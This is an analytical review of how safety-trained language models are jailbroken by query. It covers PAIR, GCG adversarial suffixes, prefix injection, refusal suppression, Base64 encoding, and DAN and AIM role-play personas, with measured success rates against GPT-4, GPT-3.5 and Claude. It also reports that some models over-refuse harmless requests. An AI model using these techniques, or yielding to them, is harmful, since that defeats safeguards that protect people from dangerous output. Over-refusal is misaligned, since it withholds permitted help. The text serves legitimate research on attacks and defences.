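# Jailbreaking safety-trained language models by query: PAIR and attacks on competing objectives

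## Safety training, jailbreaks and attacks that need only queries

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of the early ones were role-play scenarios found by trial and error. Two papers from 2023 took a more systematic approach. In July, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that some jailbreaks work because training gives a model several objectives that a prompt can set against one another, a failure the paper named competing objectives. In October, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) presented PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a procedure in which one language model searches for jailbreaks against another.

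According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attacks have become harder, but users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers train a chat model in stages, and it learns to refuse requests only in the later ones. In the first stage, called pretraining or language modelling, the model processes a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model is fluent and broadly knowledgeable, but it only continues text. If someone types in a question, the most likely continuation may be an answer or more questions.

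The second stage, instruction tuning, turns the base model into something that does what users ask. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI did this to its model GPT-3. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good replies, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative replies to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply a person would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and the team adjusted the model to maximize

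$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

In the first bracket, x is a prompt, y is the model's reply and r is the reward model's score. The term with β penalizes the model in training, π^RL, for drifting from the model trained on demonstrations, π^SFT. In the second bracket, x is a passage of ordinary pretraining text, and the term with γ rewards the model for still predicting such text well. The formula therefore trains the model both to please the raters and to model language.

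Fine-tuning on this small amount of data had a large effect. Raters preferred the replies of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The usual explanation, given in *Controllable AI* (2026), is that fine-tuning on demonstrations mostly elicits and formats abilities the model already has. If that is right, teaching a model to refuse probably leaves its underlying knowledge in place.

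Ouyang and colleagues trained their model to put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and left the harder design decisions to later work on safety training, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. The simplest method is to include harmful prompts paired with refusals among the demonstrations. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which making these pairs about 5% of the demonstrations was often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

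Developers can also use human feedback, as Anthropic did in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, a practice known as red teaming, and marked which of two replies was less harmful. A model can probably score very well on red-teaming prompts with a stock line such as "I can't answer that", and to use it at the right time, the model has to learn little more than how to recognize a harmful request. Many of Anthropic's models ended up giving the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question. Training on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts partly fixed this.

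*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harm with AI feedback. A model that would help with anything replied to a harmful prompt, criticized its reply according to a written principle, and revised it. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of replies against the principles, about ten in all, and its choices supplied the harmlessness data for a reward model. The team wanted an assistant that would explain its objections instead of being evasive, and attributed the evasiveness of their earlier models to crowdworkers who had rewarded it.

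Developers trained the models that people attacked in 2023 with recipes like these, and aimed for a fairly sharp line between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Some developers have since moved that line. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each from 0 to 1. The safety score depends on the reply, not on the user's apparent intent. Under the new policy, a question about car thieves' tactics can get a broad overview of well-known methods, whereas the old policy favoured a flat refusal. Training has also become more adversarial. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacker model earns reward for steering a conversation towards disallowed help, and a defender model earns reward for refusing or answering safely.

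### What counts as a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as starting with a prompt, P, that asks for something the model was trained to avoid. The attacker submits a modified prompt, P′, hoping for an on-topic answer to P. In one of their milder examples, P asks what tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 refused P, but when they added an instruction about how the reply should begin, it listed tools, starting with a sturdy ladder. They did not grade answers for accuracy or usefulness because they were studying whether the model still refused.

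Someone or something has to decide whether a reply counts, and researchers call this the judge. It can be a person, a rule that looks for typical refusal phrases, or another language model. With a judge in place, Chao and colleagues state the attacker's problem formally:

$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R)=1, \quad \text{where } R \sim q_T(P)$$

P is now the prompt that the attacker sends, T is the target model, and R is a reply drawn from q_T, the target's probability distribution over possible replies. Because R is random, the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time, unless the experimenter makes the model always choose its most likely token. Researchers disagree somewhat about what the judge should see. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define success against the original harmful request, because an attack may rewrite that request so heavily that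 its intent no longer shows.

The definition also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and do. Wei and colleagues gave the attacker black-box access, meaning it can send prompts through a chat interface and read the replies, but cannot see the weights or the training data. The attacker also cannot alter the message history or the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). A query is one prompt and the reply to it. An attacker can do quite a lot with queries alone, since it can read each refusal and choose the next prompt accordingly. An attack chosen or adjusted in this way is called an adaptive attack.

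A white-box attacker has access to the model's weights and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Anyone can get this access to a model with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama-2. Outsiders can only query GPT-4 or Claude, so only attacks that work through queries alone apply directly to most commercial products.

### Readable prompts and optimized strings

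Chao and colleagues sort jailbreaks into two classes. Prompt-level attacks are readable text that often resembles the social engineering con artists use on people. Before 2023, writing them mostly took human creativity and a lot of time. Token-level attacks optimize the individual tokens of the input, and the result usually looks like gibberish.

The best-known token-level attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It leaves the harmful request as it is and appends a suffix, 20 tokens long in their main comparisons. The aim is to make the model open its reply with an agreeable phrase that repeats the request, on the theory that a reply which starts by complying will go on complying. GCG therefore searches for the suffix that minimizes

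$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right)$$

where x_{1:n} is the whole input, suffix included, and x* is the agreeable opening, H tokens long. The loss is low when the model gives that opening a high probability.

Trying every possible token in every position would take far too long, so at each step GCG uses the gradients to pick the 256 replacement tokens that look most promising for each position in the suffix. It then draws 512 single-token swaps at random from these candidates, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps. They also optimized one suffix against many requests at once. A suffix tuned on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new ones for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and on 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

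GCG cannot run directly on a model that offers only queries, but its suffixes sometimes transfer. Zou and colleagues optimized several suffixes on open models and tried them on closed ones. Counting a request as broken if any suffix worked, they reported success rates of 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, measured only about 5% on the GPT models in June 2024, using different requests and a stricter judge. They thought safety patches probably caused the latest drop.

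Token-level attacks can be white-box, as GCG is, or need only queries. Xu and colleagues list several that need only queries, for instance by shuffling or perturbing the characters of a request at random until a version succeeds. PAIR also needs only queries, but it is prompt-level.

### A search procedure and an explanation

PAIR, unlike competing objectives, is a procedure. It takes a request, a target model and a query limit, and returns either a prompt that worked or nothing. An attacker model writes a prompt and, if it fails, receives the target's reply and the judge's decision before trying again.

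Wei and colleagues use "competing objectives" to name a hypothesis about why jailbreak prompts work, not any single attack. A chat model is trained to model language, follow instructions and be safe, and they argue that a prompt can force a choice between these objectives. They built a family of attacks on this idea, including prefix injection, which asks for a reply that begins with words after which a refusal is unlikely, and refusal suppression, which sets rules for the reply that exclude the usual wording of refusals.

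PAIR's attacker model may well write a prompt that exploits competing objectives by setting instruction following against safety, but the procedure runs the same way whether or not it does. PAIR therefore has a success rate for a given target and set of conditions, as do the particular attacks that Wei and colleagues built on competing objectives, but competing objectives itself does not.

### Counting successes and queries

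The standard measure is the attack success rate. For a set of N test requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

where s_i is 1 if the attack obtained a reply to request i that the judge counted as a jailbreak, and 0 otherwise.

Three sets of requests come up often. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, contains 500 harmful instructions and, for a separate test, 500 harmful strings that the attacker must get the model to output exactly. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 with text only and 110 with an image. JBB-Behaviors, the request set of JailbreakBench, has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, 45 of them taken from the other two sets or a related competition. It also has 100 harmless requests on matching topics to detect models that refuse too much.

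The success rate this formula gives depends on several choices, including how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working on any request. The success rate is then 10% with one attempt per request and about 65% with ten, even though the attack and the model are the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons are flawed because they compare rates like these, which measure different quantities. They raise similar concerns about the choice of requests and of judge. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing the number of tokens the target generates could shift the measured rate by up to 30% when the judge was a simple phrase-matching rule.

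For attacks that work by repeated querying, Chao and colleagues also report queries per success, the average number of queries the attack used on the requests where it succeeded. Because this average excludes failures, it means little without the success rate. For example, an attack might break 10 of 100 requests with 10 queries each and give up on each of the other 90 after 90 queries. Its queries per success would be 10, although it sent 8,200 queries in all, or 820 per jailbreak.

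Chao and colleagues estimate that GCG uses about 256,000 queries per request, from 500 steps of 512 candidates each. These queries run on a copy of the model that the attacker controls, where no outside provider can notice them or cut them off, so comparisons with GCG also need to adjust for this difference.

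## Competing objectives as an explanation of why refusals fail

An attack success rate measures how often refusals fail but doesn't show why. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes in how developers train chat models, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They tested this explanation by building attacks that exploit each one.

### The argument in four steps

The competing-objectives argument goes roughly like this:

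1. Developers train a chat model on several objectives: language modelling, instruction following and safety.
2. These objectives can conflict, so the best reply by one can be a bad reply by another.
3. An attacker can write a prompt on which any refusal does badly at language modelling or instruction following.
4. On such a prompt the model sometimes gives the restricted answer, because the training that favours answering outweighs the training that favours refusing.

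The first step describes how developers build these models. The second is also fairly safe. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT, their instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This was not a jailbreak, since InstructGPT had not been trained to refuse such requests, but it shows that getting better at following instructions can make a model more harmful when the instructions are harmful.

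Wei and colleagues' own contribution is in the last two steps, where "does badly" refers to how training would have scored a reply. Developers use reward models and losses only during training, and the weights are fixed by the time of an attack. Training gives the model tendencies to write some replies and avoid others, so the claim is that a trained model is unlikely to write a refusal of a kind that training would have penalized heavily. That is reasonable for prompts like those in training, but most jailbreak prompts look strange, so the argument has to assume that the tendencies carry over to them.

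### Where the conflict enters the training objective

Wei and colleagues cite the formula OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, which they treat as the basis for GPT-4, as evidence for the conflict. The formula, given in the previous section, combines the reward model's score r, a penalty weighted by β for drifting from an earlier version of the model, π^SFT, and a term weighted by γ for predicting pretraining text.

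Differences in r correspond to preferences. If one reply scores a point higher than another, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time.

The penalty for drift is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so a reply that is twice as likely as under π^SFT loses about 0.014 points (0.02 × ln 2). They included the penalty because a model trained only to maximize a reward model's score can drift towards replies that score well without being good.

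Ouyang and colleagues added the pretraining term because reinforcement learning had made their models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every training episode.

None of these terms is specifically about safety. Developers who want refusals can train the reward model to prefer them, but then the single number r has to reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a conflict, since improving one can worsen the other. The objectives can therefore compete within the reward, where following instructions competes with refusing, and between the reward and the other two terms, which keep the model close to its earlier behaviour.

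Ouyang and colleagues measured the second conflict, though not with safety in mind. Raising γ lowered the reward on held-out prompts. Raising β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, also lowered the reward and did not fully restore the lost test performance. However, human ratings of the replies hardly depended on the exact value of γ, so the terms seem to have been fairly compatible on ordinary prompts. This is consistent with the argument that the attacker has to construct the conflict.

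In InstructGPT's main training runs, the KL penalty was measured against π^SFT, not against the base model as Wei and colleagues describe. Ouyang and colleagues had already fine-tuned π^SFT on human demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, and they used the original GPT-3 as the reference only in side experiments. If the demonstrations include refusals, π^SFT may already have learned to refuse, and the penalty helps preserve those refusals along with the rest of its behaviour. The pretraining term is better evidence for Wei and colleagues' claim, since it directly rewards ordinary language modelling in the same updates that train the model to please raters.

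Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, still see the KL penalty as the problem. Fine-tuning on demonstrations does not remove harmful replies from what the reference model could write, they argue, and the penalty then keeps those replies possible in the final model. The mathematics supports them up to a point. Without the pretraining term, the policy that maximizes the objective satisfies, for any two replies a and b to the same prompt,

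$$\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(b\mid x)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference model gives a harmful reply some probability, a finite difference in reward can bring that probability very close to zero, but not exactly to zero. With β at 0.02, a one-point advantage for the refusal multiplies its odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the number is not a realistic estimate. But a penalty this weak would probably not preserve much chance of a harmful reply on a prompt where the reward model scored a refusal clearly higher. The penalty should matter more on prompts where the reward model scores the two replies almost equally, or on prompts unlike anything in training.

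Su and colleagues also tested their idea by adding a request for an ethical reply to the start of each harmful training prompt, but only in the reference model's input. Staying close to the reference then meant staying close to safer behaviour. They compared this with standard direct preference optimization, which pursues the same reward-and-KL objective without a separate reward model. Averaged over ten attacks and the plain request, the success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 AdvBench requests. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The reference does seem to matter, but most of the attacks that worked before still worked. One added sentence is a mild change to the reference, and a more thorough change might have lowered the success rate further.

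### Prefix injection

Wei and colleagues illustrate competing objectives mainly with prefix injection, the attack that got GPT-4 to answer their stop-sign question. The attacker asks the model to begin its response with words that are harmless in themselves but sound like the start of a willing answer. In a longer version, the opening is a playful sentence welcoming the request, and the attacker gives the instruction both before and after the question.

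They think the attack works in two stages. First, the model tends to write the requested opening, because asking for a reply to start with particular words is harmless and training penalizes a model for refusing harmless instructions. Then the model tends to continue with the help, because it has learned to predict text, and text that begins with a cheerful promise to help seldom turns into a refusal.

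A toy example with invented probabilities shows how much the opening could matter. Suppose that a model's reply to the stop-sign question begins either with "Sorry" or with "Sure". After "Sorry" it goes on to refuse 99% of the time, and after "Sure" it backs out and refuses only 3% of the time. If a is the probability of the requested opening and s is the probability of a refusal after it, then

$$P(\text{refusal}) = a\,s + (1-a)\times 0.99$$

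The table compares four cases. In the neutral case, the requested opening is a plain greeting, which could just as easily come before a refusal.

| Situation | Probability of the opening (a) | Refusal after the opening (s) | Overall refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request ("Sure" arises unprompted) | 5% | 3% | 94% |
| Attacker asks for "Sure" | 60% | 3% | 41% |
| Attacker asks for a neutral greeting | 80% | 94% | 95% |
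| "Sure" already inserted in the reply | 100% | 3% | 3% |

The second row changes only the chance that the model starts with "Sure" rather than "Sorry". What the model tends to do after each word is the same as in the first row, yet refusals fall by more than half. An attacker who can write directly into the model's reply does even better, as the last row shows, but Wei and colleagues' attacker has only a chat window and must rely on the model to follow the instruction.

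In an experiment much like the one in the third row, Wei and colleagues replaced the willing opening with "Hello!", and the attack lost most of its effectiveness on GPT-4. This rules out the explanations that any instruction about the opening would work or that the extra text merely confuses the model.

The fact that a willing opening helps the attacker doesn't establish which part of training is responsible. Wei and colleagues attribute the model's continuation after the opening to pretraining, but instruction tuning could produce the same habit, since its demonstrations contain many replies that start helpfully and stay helpful. A willing opening would also help the attacker if safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply. Separating these explanations would require training models with and without the relevant ingredients. Wei and colleagues had access only to closed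 commercial models, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect.

### Refusal suppression

In refusal suppression, the attacker restricts the model's vocabulary rather than dictating how its response begins. The rules, placed before and after the stop-sign question, forbid apologies, disclaimers, negative remarks about the subject and some ordinary words that often appear in refusals. None of the rules mentions safety or tells the model to answer.

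Refusal suppression relies more on instruction following than prefix injection does. A model that obeys the rules gives less probability to the tokens that usually start a refusal. Because probabilities must add up to one, other tokens become more likely, and many of those begin an answer. Suppose that refusals initially have 19 times the probability of answers, or 95% against 5%. If the rules make refusal openings 20 times less likely relative to the rest, the chance of a refusal falls to about 49%, even though the rules do nothing to directly encourage an answer about stop signs. Once the model has started an answer, it tends to continue coherently, as it does after an injected prefix.

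As another control, Wei and colleagues inverted the rules to encourage apologies and the like, and GPT-4 gave no restricted answers to any request in their main test set. The content of the rules evidently matters, not just the presence of a long list. A model could refuse within the original rules, for example by changing the subject. It often fails to do so, which suggests that its refusals depend quite heavily on a few stock phrases. This would fit the early safety training described in the previous section.

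Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in other attacks. Models tend to refuse in formal, professional language, so in style injection the attacker asks for a style that conflicts with it, such as one with no long words. In one popular jailbreak, the attacker allowed for a refusal by asking for a lecture on content policy, then a sentence dismissing it, and then the answer.

### Mismatched generalization

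Wei and colleagues also proposed a second cause, mismatched generalization, which does not require competing objectives. Pretraining uses a much larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that safety training never covers. The model can therefore understand and follow an unusual kind of prompt without having learned to refuse harmful requests of that kind.

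Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols that looks random to a person. Claude v1.3 apologized and declined when they asked it the stop-sign question in plain English, but when they asked in Base64, it decoded the text and listed suitable saws. They suspect that large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining, whereas safety training probably includes few or no requests written that way.

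The attack works only if the model can understand the encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not, so it gave neither a useful answer nor a proper refusal. GPT-4 was vulnerable because it could read them.

Instruction tuning shows the kind of generalization that seems to be missing here. More than 96% of Ouyang and colleagues' training data was in English, yet InstructGPT could follow an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. Learning to follow instructions had carried over between languages, at least some of the time. If learning to refuse carries over less well, there will be harmful requests that a model can answer but hasn't learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues list many forms besides Base64 that such requests might take, including simple ciphers, Morse code, synonyms for sensitive words, translation into other languages and unusual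 output formats.

The two failures differ in whether safety training covers the prompt. When objectives compete, the model has learned to refuse requests like this one, but something else in the prompt outweighs that training. In mismatched generalization, the model may not have learned to refuse such requests at all. The remedies should therefore differ. Adding encoded requests to the safety data ought to help against encoded requests, but adding more plain stop-sign questions would do little against prefix injection if the model already refuses the plain question reliably.

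*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction in terms of training data. It places competing objectives where helpful and harmful replies overlap, and mismatched generalization in the parts of the pretraining data that preference training did not cover. It sensibly adds a third category, lack of robustness, for harmful requests that preference training covered with too few examples to make refusals reliable.

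Even the Base64 example is not purely a case of mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues found that asking for the answer in Base64 made the attack much stronger than encoding the question alone. Their explanation is that what the model has already written affects whether it goes on to refuse, and that a refusal is less likely to follow an encoded beginning. Prefix injection exploits the same property.

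### Role-play and combined attacks

Researchers still sort attacks by these two failures, as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does. An injected prefix or a Base64 string is easy to sort this way, but role-play, one of the oldest and most popular kinds of jailbreak, is much harder.

The best-known role-play prompt is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which tells the model to play a character without restrictions. Wei and colleagues attribute its success to competing objectives. Its dense instructions for playing the character draw on instruction following, and it tells the model to begin its reply with the character's name, which works like an injected prefix. But DAN could just as well be a case of mismatched generalization, if safety training contained too few requests framed as fiction.

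Claude v1.3 provides some evidence for this second reading. It resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, including ones that worked on GPT-4, and they saw signs that Anthropic had trained it specifically to refuse harmful role-play. If more training examples fixed the weakness, the cause may have been that safety training hadn't covered enough of these prompts. However, Claude also refused a harmless control request under the same role-play prompts, so it may simply have learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak persona. That would stop DAN regardless of which failure had made it work, so the result doesn't settle the question.

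Attacks that use fixed openings are also hard to classify. Wei and colleagues attribute the success of a requested opening to competing objectives. The 2025 taxonomy does the same for personas, but it classifies an opening inserted directly into the model's reply as mismatched generalization, reasoning that the attacker has pushed the reply outside what preference training covered. In the toy example, the two attacks differ only in how often the willing opening appears, which is 60% of the time when requested and 100% when inserted. It seems odd to give them different causes when what happens after the opening is identical.

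Many of the strongest attacks combine several techniques. Wei and colleagues used prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 in a single prompt, which succeeded more often than any of the three alone. The encoding may make the request harder for safety training to catch, while prefix injection and refusal suppression may make a refusal less likely if it is caught. Because the prompt's success has no single cause, the taxonomy has a separate class for mixed attacks.

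Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, drew a different conclusion from combined attacks. They attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by combining an expert persona, a table contrasting good and bad answers, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. The table alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and all three together succeeded 71.4% of the time. They attribute the increase to mismatched generalization, arguing that the model had learned to handle each technique separately but not the combination.

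A jump like that can occur even if the model has no special weakness to combinations. In another invented example, a model refuses a request 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1, and two techniques each cut those odds by a factor of ten. With either technique alone, the model still refuses about 66% of the time. If their effects simply multiply, using both reduces refusals to 16%. Two techniques that look rather weak separately can therefore have a large effect together, whatever causes each effect. Shida and colleagues' test was also small, with 70 prompts in seven categories, and the table and the confidence rating reached 71.4% without the persona, so the experiment provides little evidence about role-play in particular.

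In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about their own labels. Their earlier attack rewrote harmful requests as verse, and they classed it as mismatched generalization because safety data contains little poetry. Their new attack hides the request in a short science-fiction story and asks for a literary analysis of the plot. They connect the story form with mismatched generalization and the respectable analytical task with competing objectives, but they think both mechanisms probably operate in both attacks. This seems right, because almost any elaborate prompt is both unusual and full of instructions, so an analyst can nearly always find some of each failure in it afterwards.

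### Looking for the difference inside a model

If competing objectives and mismatched generalization are different failures, a model's internal activity might differ between them. With competing objectives, that activity should reflect that the request is harmful even though the model fails to refuse, while with mismatched generalization it should show no sign of the harm.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured harm recognition and refusal separately, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They averaged the model's internal activations over 300 harmful prompts and over 300 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. They did this at two positions. The direction at the last token of the user's request tracks whether the model registers harm, while the direction at the tokens between the request and the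 reply tracks whether the model is about to refuse. They then checked how strongly successful jailbreaks activated each direction.

| Successful prompts | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful requests, for comparison | Active | Active |
| DAN (role-play) | Active | Suppressed |
| CodeAttack (request hidden in a programming task) | Suppressed | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |

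Competing objectives would predict the DAN result, which is probably the best evidence for Wei and colleagues' view of role-play. The CodeAttack result fits mismatched generalization, because these prompts looked much like harmless ones to the model. Chua and colleagues also measured both signals over the first 32 tokens of the replies. For DAN and PAIR, the signals returned strongly once the model had begun to write harmful text, but it kept writing. They conclude that the model recognized the harm too late to change course, which is close to what Wei and colleagues supposed about a reply that has already started.

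PAIR fits neither pattern. The model apparently did not represent the request as harmful, yet it showed the signal that normally precedes a refusal, and then answered. The model may represent PAIR's rewritten requests as milder, but that would not explain the active refusal signal. An answer despite that signal suggests that these two directions capture only part of what determines the reply.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with such signals. It reports that an internal score can detect harmful intent well and still rank successful attacks below failed ones, a result that held across several models, attack families and judges. Chua and colleagues compared attack types using only jailbreaks that had worked. Without failed DAN prompts for comparison, it is hard to know whether a suppressed refusal signal caused the successes or appears in role-play prompts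 whether or not they work.

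## How often attacks built on competing objectives succeeded

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including the plain request and several controls, on three commercial models. For every request in their main test set, at least one attack worked. On their own, prefix injection and refusal suppression had success rates of only 0% to 28%.

### Models, requests and labels

The three models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Newer models have long since replaced them. Wei and colleagues collected each model's replies within six days to reduce interference from updates, and set the models to always choose the most likely token.

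The main test set had 32 requests. Half were harmful examples that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4, and half were chosen from Anthropic's red-teaming data to cover all of its harm categories. Examples like these had informed the models' safety training, so it should have been difficult to get the models to comply with them.

The team also tested their attacks on these 32 requests during development, which could make the attacks look better than they are. They therefore built a second set of 317 requests and did not look at it until they had collected the data. GPT-4 wrote the candidates, and the team removed near-duplicates and any request that GPT-4 or Claude would answer when asked plainly. The two sets are probably similar, because GPT-4 was given the original 32 requests as examples. The second set is therefore a good test of whether the attacks were tuned to those 32 requests, but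 a weaker test of whether they would work on very different ones.

The authors labelled more than 5,500 replies by hand. They counted a reply as a success if it was harmful and on topic. They marked it as unclear if the model neither refused nor gave such an answer, for example because it had misread an encoded question. They did not score accuracy or usefulness, though they thought the answers often looked informative.

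The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks that used languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time on average when judged by a keyword rule, but 2.7% of the time when judged by a language model following the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. The gap would probably be much smaller for Wei and colleagues' results, because their labels already excluded garbled and off-topic replies.

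### Simple attacks and their controls

The table gives success rates on the 32 requests. Style injection here means rules against long words and punctuation.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Prefix injection with a neutral opening | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
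| Refusal suppression with inverted rules | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Style injection | 22% | 25% | 69% |

With so few requests, these figures are rough. Prefix injection worked on 7 of the 32 requests on GPT-4. One standard formula for a 95% interval, due to Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With p̂ = 7/32, n = 32 and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson score interval runs from 11% to 39%. The formula assumes that the requests are a random sample, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

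Comparing the willing opening with the neutral one gives weaker evidence on GPT-4 than the percentages suggest. Both versions ran on the same requests, so only the requests where their results differed are informative. The willing opening worked on seven requests and the neutral one on two. If those two were among the seven, the results differed on five requests, and the willing opening worked on all five. Five coin flips would all land the same way about 6% of the time, and with less overlap the result looks more like chance. The evidence is better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the willing opening worked on nine requests and the neutral one on one. Chance would produce a split like that at most about 2% of the time.

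Refusal suppression clearly outperformed the inverted rules, succeeding on eight requests against none, but this is a fairly easy test because the inverted rules encourage apologies and so should produce more refusals. The plain request, which worked once on GPT-4, is a more neutral comparison. A gap of eight to one would arise by chance at most about 4% of the time.

It is less obvious why prefix injection failed completely on Claude when refusal suppression sometimes worked. The opening that Wei and colleagues used in this test sounds like a gleeful villain, so Claude's apparent training against harmful role-play may have covered it too. A blander but still compliant opening might have done better, but they did not report one.

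A very small test also covered four milder requests. Two were for personal information about real people, and two were for personal details the model doesn't have, such as its favourite film. Refusal suppression got at least one answer of each kind from both GPT-4 and Claude. Prefix injection did so only with GPT-4, which had already given out personal information when asked directly.

### Role-play

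Wei and colleagues tested four popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website. The most successful was AIM, which tells the model to play an adviser with no morals. It worked for 75% of the 32 requests on GPT-4, 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none on Claude.

Claude resisted the other three almost as well. The paper's text reports a 0% success rate for every role-play attack on Claude, but its tables list one at 9%, or three requests. That prompt told the model to rant about the request and then continue with a fixed sentence, so it included a form of prefix injection.

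Claude's resistance was sometimes selective. As a control, the team asked each model under each attack to name the mythical horse with a horn. Claude failed to answer under AIM and one other role-play prompt, which suggests that it was reacting to the persona. It did answer under the other two role-play prompts, where it refused all or nearly all of the harmful requests.

Other attacks still worked on Claude. Hiding a request among unrelated tasks succeeded for 47% of requests. Using GPT-4 to pick out a request's sensitive words, then splitting those words into fragments, succeeded for 59%. Wei and colleagues concluded that training against particular attacks is not enough.

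### Combined attacks

The highest success rates on GPT-4 and Claude came from prompts that combined prefix injection and refusal suppression with Base64 encoding, the paper's main example of mismatched generalization.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base64 alone | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Base64, prefix injection and refusal suppression | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| The same with style injection | 69% | 84% | 3% |
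| The same with style injection, website content and formatting rules | 94% | 81% | 3% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read Base64 and also failed the harmless control question, so its low rates are not a sign of better safety training.

On Claude, the first combination worked on 21 requests. Used alone, prefix injection worked on none, refusal suppression on 5 and Base64 on 12, for a total of at most 17 different requests. The combination therefore worked on at least four requests where all three attacks had failed individually. On GPT-4, the combination worked on 18 requests and the separate attacks on up to 26, so the same comparison doesn't show whether the combination worked on any requests where the separate attacks had failed.

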